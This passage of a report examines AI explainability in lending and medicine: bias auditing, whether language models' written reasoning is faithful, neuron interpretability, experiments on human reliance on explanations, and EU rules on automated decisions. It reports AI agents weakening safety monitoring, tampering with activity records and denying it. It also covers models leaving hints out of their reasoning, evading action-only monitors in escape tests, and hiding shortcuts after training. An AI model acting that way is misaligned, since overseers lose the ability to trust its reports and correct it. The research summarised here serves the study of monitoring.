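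The German Credit model that Slack and colleagues altered still based most of its real decisions on gender, so a simple count of its results for men and women would have revealed an enormous gap. Bordt and colleagues accordingly advise an examiner who can query a model to ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions directly. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) supports this advice. The size of the attributions did not identify which decisions bias had changed, so the researchers altered the inputs linked to protected characteristics and observed the effect on each decision.

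Testing can also miss faults in a model, and true explanations can help find them. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell Christian from atheist posts in online discussion groups. It correctly classified 94% of the posts they had held back for testing. LIME then showed that the model was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were atheist.

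The test missed this because the held-back posts came from the same collection and had the same quirk. Posts from another source would probably have exposed it, but only if someone had thought to try them. A supervisor could use explanations as hints about what to test next, then run those tests on data that the model's supplier did not choose.

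## Can language models say truthfully why they acted?

Methods such as SHAP and LIME suit models that turn a row of figures into a score. A language model that reads a whole loan file and drafts a recommendation is harder to analyse with them, but a loan officer can ask it for its reasons. The reply will usually be fluent and plausible. It will sometimes be true, but nobody can reliably tell when from the text alone.

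### Three sources of explanation

If the officer asks afterwards why the model recommended refusal, the model generates a new piece of text by predicting one word fragment, or token, after another, as it does for any text. Nothing in that process forces the reply to match the calculations that produced the recommendation. The model may list the reasons a sensible underwriter would give for turning down such a file, whether or not they affected its recommendation.

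A model's account of what it did can also be plainly false. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its AI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then denied it, ABC News reported. OpenAI said this might be benign over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer deserves more trust because it can help cause the answer. A typical language model can do only a limited amount of arithmetic before it has to write the next token. If it writes that debts of £14,000 are 47% of an income of £30,000, it can read that figure back and use it in the next step. When a problem is too long to solve before writing the next token, the model has to write down some of the working.

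Researchers can also study the numbers inside the network as it runs, which could in principle reveal steps that the model never wrote down. This requires access to the model's parameters, which most firms that build on a leading commercial model do not have.

Those firms often cannot read the raw written reasoning either. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveys what AI suppliers let customers see, found that OpenAI provided summaries of the reasoning and that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models omitted the reasoning by default. Google let customers view the thinking process in one of its consoles. A bank that reads a summary has to trust that the summary is accurate, as well as trusting the reasoning itself.

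### What the hint experiments test

In an early test in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models multiple-choice questions with worked answers, arranged so that the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, this time putting hints in the questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%.

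These experiments work because researchers run each question with and without the hint. If the answer changes, they know the hint mattered and can check whether the reasoning mentions it. Researchers still use this design. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) runs six tests on 12 models, and four of the six check for an outside influence such as a hint. A separate model, the monitor, reads the reasoning without seeing the final answer and predicts something about the tested model's behaviour. In one test it has to detect a hint, and in another it has to judge whether stored information about a user has influenced a recommendation. The remaining two tests cover other behaviour, such as which theorems the model applied to a problem.

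*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates why a model gave an answer from what steps it took, a distinction that tends to get lost when people call reasoning "faithful". Suppose a model needs to write out an applicant's monthly repayments to work out whether a loan is affordable. Its reasoning may show every step of that sum correctly but omit that a foreign surname decided a borderline case, so a validator who checked the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

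The gap between a model's stated and actual reasons matters most when its answer looks innocent. A deliberately wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake, so only the model's reasoning would reveal that it was deliberate. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that monitoring can fail in this situation.

### Why models are writing less of it down

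The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, calls a system monitorable to the extent that people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Its *Technical primer* (2026) names financial services among the high-stakes settings where this matters. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight could degrade. By December AISI had test results, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

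One of these properties is that models need to write down their working. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write any. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The previous best was about six minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, but the increase is large.

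Much of the cause seems to lie in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Developers measure success at this stage by perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives them all 50% has a perplexity of 2.

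OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining could solve more problems without written reasoning. Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. The link with perplexity exists plausibly because ordinary text often gives an answer without the working, so a model that predicts such text well has had to learn to do some of the working without writing it out. If so, the trend is a by-product of making models better, and developers cannot easily avoid it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence for the link and asks every leading laboratory to publish evidence on it from its own models, as OpenAI has.

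A second property is how far a model can control what its reasoning shows. AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Wang and colleagues found that this control can increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and with training on text written by other models. Control differs from concealment, though. *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that the relationship between how well models follow such instructions and how well a monitor can read them varied with the instruction and the test.

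AISI also told models to escape from simulated restricted environments. Recent models succeeded more often than earlier ones at evading a monitor that checked only their actions. These models had their safeguards switched off, and the one with the highest success rate refused to try in 64% of its runs, 凤凰网科技 reports. AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use without being told to.

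Observation can also change the reasoning a model writes. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. An auditor who announces an inspection may therefore see different reasoning from what the model would write when working on customers' files.

### Google's training accident

Training meant to improve a model can make its written reasoning less truthful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that was supposed to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to get credit for a task without doing it properly. The penalty was accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

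When training penalises a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, the model can reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about fewer of them. Training favours whichever change is easier. An engineer who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty had worked very well. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

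This policy removes one cause of unfaithful reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several others, including pressure from monitors and designs that let models reason without producing text. It also points out that the same model writes both the reasoning and the final answer, so rewarding certain answers can change the reasoning even if nobody grades the reasoning itself.

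A bank could do deliberately what Google did by mistake. Its compliance department might want the lending assistant never to mention an applicant's neighbourhood, and train it on examples of reasoning that leave neighbourhoods out. The assistant's reasoning would then look cleaner, but its decisions might stay the same, and the department would have lost the easiest way to discover that neighbourhood affected them.

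### Reading the neurons instead

If a model's text is unreliable, researchers can examine its computation instead. A neuron is a small unit in a network that produces a single number, and it "fires" when that number is far from zero. For years many researchers thought that neurons were the wrong thing to study. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, from a network that classifies pictures, fired for both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore often trained a second model to separate these mixed responses and studied that instead, but the second model was also an approximation and could be inaccurate.

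In October 2026, Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped produce some of this evidence, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread it. Cammarata proposes that a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things usually began with one idea and spread to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata estimates that in the open language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative firing separately, and about 7% have two related jobs. The account is a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

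In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested the idea on a related model. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron firings at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of individual neurons. Using only a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. That figure comes from comparisons with random text, which makes the task fairly easy, and the descriptions work best when a neuron fires strongly. Still, the descriptions had to make predictions that could be checked, which most explanations of language models have not had to do. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (November 2026) reported a compatible finding, that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

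Other researchers are less impressed. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports the view of Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Hilton and Cammarata can both be right, because it is possible to know what most parts of a model respond to without knowing what they do together.

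The second problem is harder in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

In the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, about 320 neurons per layer were enough to keep predictions nearly unchanged. At that rate, explaining one refused loan would mean accounting for 12.8 million neuron firings if the model had 40 layers and the applicant's file were 1,000 tokens long. AI agents could describe the firings, but someone would still have to work out which ones led to the refusal, switch those off to check that the recommendation changes, and reduce the result to a few sentences for the applicant. Several different summaries could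 be defensible, depending on what was left out, which is the same difficulty that SHAP and LIME have.

Nobody has yet published an account of this kind for a real lending or hiring decision by a leading commercial model. Recent work makes such an account seem more achievable than it did in 2023, but for now a bank could not keep a promise to give a customer an explanation based on neurons.

### A fragile safeguard or a false comfort?

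Many safety researchers regard models' written reasoning as valuable but easy to lose. Korbak and colleagues (2025) argue that developers are lucky to have this tool and cannot count on keeping it, according to *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Recent incidents partly support this view. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken monitoring, but that their reasoning stayed transparent when they did so. METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that agents had successfully tampered with their reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

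The opposing view is that such text does harm by reassuring people. Careful reasoning looks like a record of how the model decided, so a reader may stop checking. The hint experiments show that the reasoning can omit what changed the answer, and the Google accident shows that it can become cleaner without a matching improvement in behaviour.

Which view fits depends on what the reader uses the model's stated reasoning for. Suppose a bank's language model recommends 10,000 refusals a year, and the applicant's nationality decides 100 of them. The stated reasoning gives nationality as a reason in 40 of those cases and in no others. Those 40 cases are enough to show that something is wrong with the model. But 60 of the other 9,960 refusals are also discriminatory. That is 0.6%, compared with 1% of all refusals, so an individual applicant learns very little from reasoning that doesn't mention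 nationality.

Written reasoning is therefore more useful for detecting misconduct than for ruling it out. Even for detection, it probably works better on long and complicated misconduct than on a quick decision. Refusing a loan is presumably much easier than solving a 40-minute competition problem, so a leading model may not need to write anything down. For decisions like these, reasoning that looks harmless may already give false reassurance. A bank would learn more by changing the nationality in the file and rerunning the model several times, since its answers vary.

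The choice also has legal consequences. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not give up monitoring to make AI more capable. Wang and colleagues' results suggest this advice would be difficult to follow, because the training that makes models more capable also seems to make them harder to monitor.

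### One model behind many products

The bank in the example probably rents a general-purpose model from a large developer rather than building its own, as do many other lenders, insurers and employers, and adds its own instructions and data. Each product built on that model inherits its behavior, including what the model leaves out of its reasoning.

Suppose thirty lenders use the same model. When nationality influences a decision, the model's explanation mentions it in 40 cases out of 100, but an update lowers that to 10. Nothing changes in the lenders' own software. Each lender sees its warnings fall by three-quarters and might reasonably conclude that the new version discriminates less. Comparing results would not help, since all thirty would see the same drop. If the update had stopped the model from mentioning nationality at all, none of the lenders would have received any warnings.

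A lender can often keep using an older version of a model for a while, but suppliers eventually retire old versions. The lender can also run its own hint tests after every update if it can see the model's reasoning. If it receives only a summary, it cannot tell whether the model or the summary left out the hint.

The supplier is in a much better position to check, because it can read the full reasoning and test each version before release. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes what the supplier could publish. It treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions, each with its own indicator. When several indicators worsen together, the earliest condition that fails shows where monitoring first broke down. A single warning from the supplier, sent before the update, could reach all thirty lenders before any of them took a drop in what the model discloses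 as a sign that it had become fairer.

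## Do explanations help people catch an AI system's mistakes?

Even a faithful explanation prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Banks and hospitals often rely on their staff to do this. A loan officer, for example, is expected to read why the model recommends refusing a loan, notice when the reason makes no sense, and overrule the recommendation. In experiments with thousands of people, explanations on average improved decisions slightly or not at all, and in several experiments they made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

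### What an explanation adds to advice

In the standard experiment, researchers divide people into three groups and give them similar cases to judge, such as whether a borrower will repay. One group decides alone, another gets the AI's advice, and the third gets the advice with an explanation. The fair test of the explanation compares the two groups that got advice, because the difference between the third group and the group that decided alone would also include the effect of the advice.

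*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of results from 27 articles. It measures effects in standard deviations, which express how much scores vary from person to person, so that easy and hard tasks can be compared on one scale. Adding explanations to AI advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is about one more correct decision in every hundred.

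Even this estimate may be too high. In the studies at low risk of bias, the gain was only 0.05, with an interval of −0.04 to 0.14, so it could easily be due to chance. In the studies at high risk, it was 0.28. Haag rated studies as higher risk for problems such as not reporting how people were assigned to groups, or dropping participants after the experiment had begun. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

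People who got both advice and an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who worked alone. Most of that benefit seems to come from the advice.

The estimate has barely changed in four years. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) estimated an effect of 0.07 from only nine articles, with an interval of −0.15 to 0.30. But the effect may differ greatly between settings. They calculated that the true effect in another study could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74, a range that includes both serious harm and a large benefit.

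The kind of explanation doesn't seem to account for these differences. Haag found gains of 0.11 for feature attributions and 0.07 for similar past cases, and a loss of 0.02 for counterfactuals, but the gaps between these figures could be due to chance. People in these experiments had to judge whether the advice was right, and a counterfactual, such as that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, doesn't help much with that.

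Evidence from medical specialists is thinner. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 literature review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone and 87.7% with AI predictions. Also highlighting the parts of the scan that had influenced the AI raised their accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

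Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 74 studies and asked whether a person and an AI together did better than whichever of them was better alone. On average the pair did worse, and explanations did not fix this. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) separated out the studies from this set that told people the right answer after each case (outcome feedback).

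With explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone (interval −0.48 to −0.11). With explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 above, but that figure comes from only 24 results and its interval, −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. None of the 74 studies tested feedback by giving it to only some participants, so something else about the studies with feedback could explain the difference.

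The figure of −0.31 does not mean that explanations were worse than advice alone. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 70% of the time, an AI alone 85%, and the doctor with the AI's explained advice 80%. The doctor has gained 10 percentage points, but this analysis still counts the pair as a failure because the AI would have done better alone.

### How a better score can hide missed mistakes

Most of these results are averages over all cases. An average can rise while people catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

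Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without explanations, people accept 85% of its correct advice and 60% of its wrong advice. With explanations, they find the advice more convincing and accept 95% of the correct advice and 80% of the wrong advice.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 80 | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 20 | 8 | 4 |
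| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 76 | 80 |

The explanations raised accuracy by four points, so they worked by the usual measure. But a bank that employs these people to catch the model's mistakes now catches half as many. It could get at least as many correct decisions by following the model every time, without human review.

The gain in accuracy depends on the model being good. If it were right in only 60 of the 100 cases and people behaved the same way, they would make 67 correct decisions without explanations and 65 with them. A credit model that is right 80% of the time overall may be right only 60% of the time for self-employed applicants, or for everyone after a recession has changed who can repay. The bank most needs its staff to disagree with the model in those situations.

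An experiment therefore has to report separately how people responded to correct advice and how they responded to wrong advice. Haag could compare only overall accuracy, so the 0.09 figure may include the effects of explanations that worked like those in the table.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In a randomised trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations could protect clinicians from faulty models, as regulatory guidance had suggested. They recruited hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

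Each clinician reviewed descriptions, test results and chest X-rays of patients admitted with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients with no AI, three with a standard model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations were images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction.

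Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how far each kind of help moved it, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The harm from the biased model was much larger than the benefit from the standard model. Explanations reduced that harm by 2.3 points (the table's figures are rounded), but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the trial could not establish that they helped. It also could not rule out a benefit of seven points, which would have undone more than half of the harm.

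These explanations should have been unusually easy to use. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they plainly showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which has nothing to do with why someone cannot breathe. The clinicians' accuracy still fell. Making explanations more faithful would not solve this problem, because these explanations had already shown the clinicians the fault.

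In the trial, the bias caused the harm, and the explanations failed to prevent most of it. The fall was 9.1 points among clinicians who saw explanations and larger among those who saw none. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a paper that favours verifying AI outputs over explaining them, mentions the 9.1-point fall while arguing that transparency can be counterproductive, but the trial does not prove that explanations mislead clinicians.

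### When a language model writes the explanation

A heat map laid over an X-ray takes some effort to interpret, while a language model can write an explanation that reads like a colleague's opinion. Office workers and the public now see this written kind most often. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds.

In the study, 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. The next table shows how much each form of help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

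| Form of help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The more a form of help improved people's decisions when the AI was right, the more it harmed them when the AI was wrong. This would be expected if explanations mostly made people more likely to follow the AI. The written explanations came out best overall only because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with a bare prediction, they improved decisions by 4.8 points when the AI was right and worsened them by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people kept reacting the same way, they would do more harm than good once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

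The texts seldom included invented symptoms. More often, they applied vague criteria, such as whether one half of a mole matches the other, to features that were hard to see in the photograph. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that the lay participants found vague or generic explanations more convincing. This may be because a vague statement gives a reader little to disagree with.

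Xu and colleagues found that 153 primary care physicians did better, even though they had the harder task of naming the skin disease themselves. Wrong advice did not lower their accuracy in the same way. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a written explanation, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), but the difference between those figures was not statistically significant. The explanations did help the physicians know when they were likely to be right.

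The physicians' results are weak evidence that expertise protects people from persuasive text, because the physicians had little accuracy to lose. Working alone, they put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time. The clinicians in the JAMA trial were also experts, and their accuracy fell about 10 percentage points from 73.0% with a biased model. Xu and colleagues warn that their two studies are not directly comparable.

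The same pattern appears outside medicine. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), from Harvard Business School, describes an experiment in which 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 proposals for a health innovation prize. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and some also saw its reasons. Recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with reasons did not, even though people followed them more. The reasons were especially persuasive when GPT-4 recommended rejection, so screeners turned down more proposals that an independent panel of experts would have kept. However, an earlier analysis of the same experiment found that people did better with either form of help than alone, so the advantage of recommendations without reasons may depend on how the researchers analyse the data.

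In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether the persuasiveness of explanations affects how people use AI predictions. They had a language model write neutral, mildly persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations of its own predictions about people's incomes and students' results. None of the three made the 320 lay participants more accurate than seeing the prediction alone did. Even neutral explanations made people follow the AI significantly more often. Extremely persuasive ones had less of this effect, perhaps because people noticed the attempt to persuade them.

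In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Marusich and colleagues found that explanations increased people's agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones. If that is correct, toning down an AI's language will not be enough to keep people from accepting its mistakes, because calmly stated reasons are also persuasive.

### A result in favour of explanations

The best recent evidence that explanations do help comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation. The interval around that estimate ran from 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the effect could be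 tiny or very large.

Some of the gain may have come from more accurate advice. GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it only gave an answer. Spitzer and colleagues tested this by looking only at cases in which every version of the AI's output was equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, the step-by-step explanations had no significant effect. They point out that this test excludes the cases where the AI made the most difference. Another of their analyses, which adjusted for whether the AI was right, still favoured the step-by-step version.

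The researchers believe the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, but their figures only partly support this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the full reasoning followed the AI in 30.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% for those who saw only the diagnosis. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by persuading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses.

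Radiologists did much worse with a third format, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. When the first diagnosis and its justification were both wrong, they still followed it 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop considering other diagnoses. This matters for hospitals because doctors are taught to think in such lists, and a designer might well have picked this format as the safest.

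### Why people accept a bad explanation

*Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, offers an explanation for these mixed results. Two hundred people classified prices, first alone and then with AI advice, and half of them also saw which features had driven the advice. The researchers counted how often people gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Seeing how the AI worked directly reduced these switches, but it also made people think the AI was more competent and feel that the decision was more the AI's responsibility. Both of these perceptions were associated with accepting wrong advice more often.

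An explanation may therefore both help and harm the same person, and the balance could differ between tasks. The experiment randomly assigned explanations but not trust or feelings of responsibility, so the evidence for the effects of those two factors is correlational.

Some people prefer not to see an AI's explanation. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They often chose not to find out why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, even though the explanation could have shown whether race or gender had played a part. They were most likely to skip it when their bonuses depended on repayment. The way a bank pays its staff could therefore undo the benefit of excellent explanation software.

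### Designs that have helped

Attempts to reduce overreliance have mostly changed what people do with an AI system's advice. One approach is to make the advice easy to check. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and concluded that explanations were often not enough to improve accuracy, but that people who put more effort into verification were less complacent about bad recommendations. They also cite earlier work which found that people trust a system too much when its output is hard to verify.

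The time it takes to check a decision matters because staff have to do it so often. An officer with 100 loan files would need 50 hours to check them at 30 minutes each, but less than three and a half hours at two minutes each. An explanation such as "The model read the income as £3,000 a year, and the payslip is attached" lets the officer find a missing zero in seconds, while "Low income added 12 points to the risk" gives the officer nothing to check against the file.

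Checks like this work for facts but are much less useful for forecasts, because no document in the file can prove that an applicant will repay. Even after verifying the model's inputs, the officer still has to decide whether to believe its prediction.

Another approach is to make people form their own judgement before they see the AI's advice. In the skin disease studies, when the AI was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they saw its suggestion from the start than if they gave their own diagnosis first. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) says the findings suggest that software should make users commit to a first judgement before it shows them the AI's output.

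However, people who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may resist good advice as well as bad. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which early suggestions made doctors significantly more accurate, while suggestions that arrived after the doctors had formed a view had little effect. Asking for a first judgement therefore makes most sense where missing one of the AI's mistakes does much more harm than ignoring one of its correct answers.

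Smaller interventions can also help. Marusich and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo and colleagues (2025) that tested ways to influence how people rely on a language model. A disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to improve how people relied on the model. Other measures reduced overreliance but made people slower. A hospital might accept a slower decision about a biopsy but not about a patient in intensive care.

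Feedback is the most promising idea, though perhaps the hardest to put into practice. Berger and colleagues argue that explanations help when people can learn from experience which ones to believe. But Marusich and colleagues told participants the right answer after every choice, and the explanations still did not improve their accuracy. Twenty test cases may have been too few to learn from, or the explanations may have given no useful sign of when the AI was wrong.

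Lenders also get slow and one-sided feedback. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether an approved borrower repays, and will never find out whether a refused one would have. The officer can learn from wrongful approvals but not from wrongful refusals, which are the errors that hurt applicants. Practising on old files helps only partly, because the bank knows the outcomes only of loans it made. To learn about wrongful refusals, it could approve a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse, if it is willing to pay for the defaults.

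Explanations may also work better when people see them before they start on the cases rather than during them. *Knowing (Not) to Know* studied 149 German estate agents predicting flat prices and 200 finance and insurance professionals predicting whether borrowers would repay. Some were first shown how an AI generally used each piece of information. Participants then chose, case by case, whether to make the prediction themselves or delegate it to the AI. Those who had seen the explanation judged their own ability more accurately and delegated more often and more effectively. They benefited mainly when the AI's logic differed from their own, which made them less overconfident.

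That is an improvement in a task close to lending, but the participants weren't catching mistakes. They handed over cases without seeing the AI's predictions, so they couldn't reject bad ones. The result suggests that explanations can help a firm decide which cases to give to people and which to the model. A firm that relies on staff to review the model's output would need other evidence.

### From one officer to many organisations

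Most of this research was done in conditions unlike ordinary work. In the studies that Berger and colleagues re-examined, people typically judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes controlled studies of oversight for mostly using artificial tasks and proxy measures. Many participants were members of the public recruited online, who had no stake in the outcomes of the cases they judged, such as whether a fictional borrower defaulted.

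The AI in these experiments was also wrong unusually often, in two of the 12 skin photographs and at least a fifth of the radiology cases, because researchers need errors to study. A model in use might be wrong once in a hundred cases. Earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti discuss found that more accurate systems can increase people's trust and so make them check less. Staff could therefore catch a smaller share of mistakes in a real office than in the laboratory, although a better model would make fewer mistakes.

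The written explanations came from GPT-4 and closely related models, which are now old. Marusich and colleagues compared their texts with those of newer models and do not expect very different results. A more accurate model would improve the average, for the reason given in the melanoma example, but it is unknown whether its remaining errors would be easier or harder to notice.

None of these experiments measured what happens when many organisations use the same model. If five lenders use one, it might wrongly recommend that all five refuse the same applicant. If each lender's loan officer independently accepts wrong advice 60% of the time, as people did without explanations in the earlier example, the chance that all five refuse is 0.6^5, or about 8%. If explanations raise that acceptance rate to 80%, the chance roughly quadruples to 0.8^5, or about 33%, even though each lender's overall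 accuracy would improve.

The true risk could be even higher, because the five officers would read much the same persuasive text and might all be misled by the same sentence. Researchers could measure this before a real failure occurs. Lenders that share a supplier could put identical test files with known errors into their officers' queues, then count the errors that nobody at any of the lenders caught.

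## What must people be told about automated decisions that affect them?

An explanation that is of little use to the loan officer may still help the applicant, who knows whether the bank has the right income on file and has a strong reason to check. In the European Union, the applicant can ask for an explanation if a machine made the decision. In the United States, lenders must give reasons for a refusal whether or not a machine was involved.

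### Before and after the refusal

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018. Under Article 13, a bank that collects data from an applicant must say whether it will make an automated decision, and must give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 14 requires the same when the data come from someone else, such as a credit agency. Article 15 lets the applicant ask for this information later, including after a refusal, and the bank normally has a month to reply.

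Article 22 restricts the decision itself. A bank may not make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects "based solely on automated processing" unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the applicant has explicitly agreed. If the bank relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can still demand a human review, give their own view and contest the result.

The word "solely" used to leave a gap when a bank refused a loan because of a credit agency's score. The agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the bank could say that it did not know how the score was calculated. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to agree or refuse a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains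 in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The agency therefore owes the applicant an explanation. But if loan officers often overrule the score, the bank may not be drawing on it strongly, and the applicant may lose the right to an explanation.

### What counts as meaningful information

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court set out what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit too low. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, and said it had weighted certain data about her equally.

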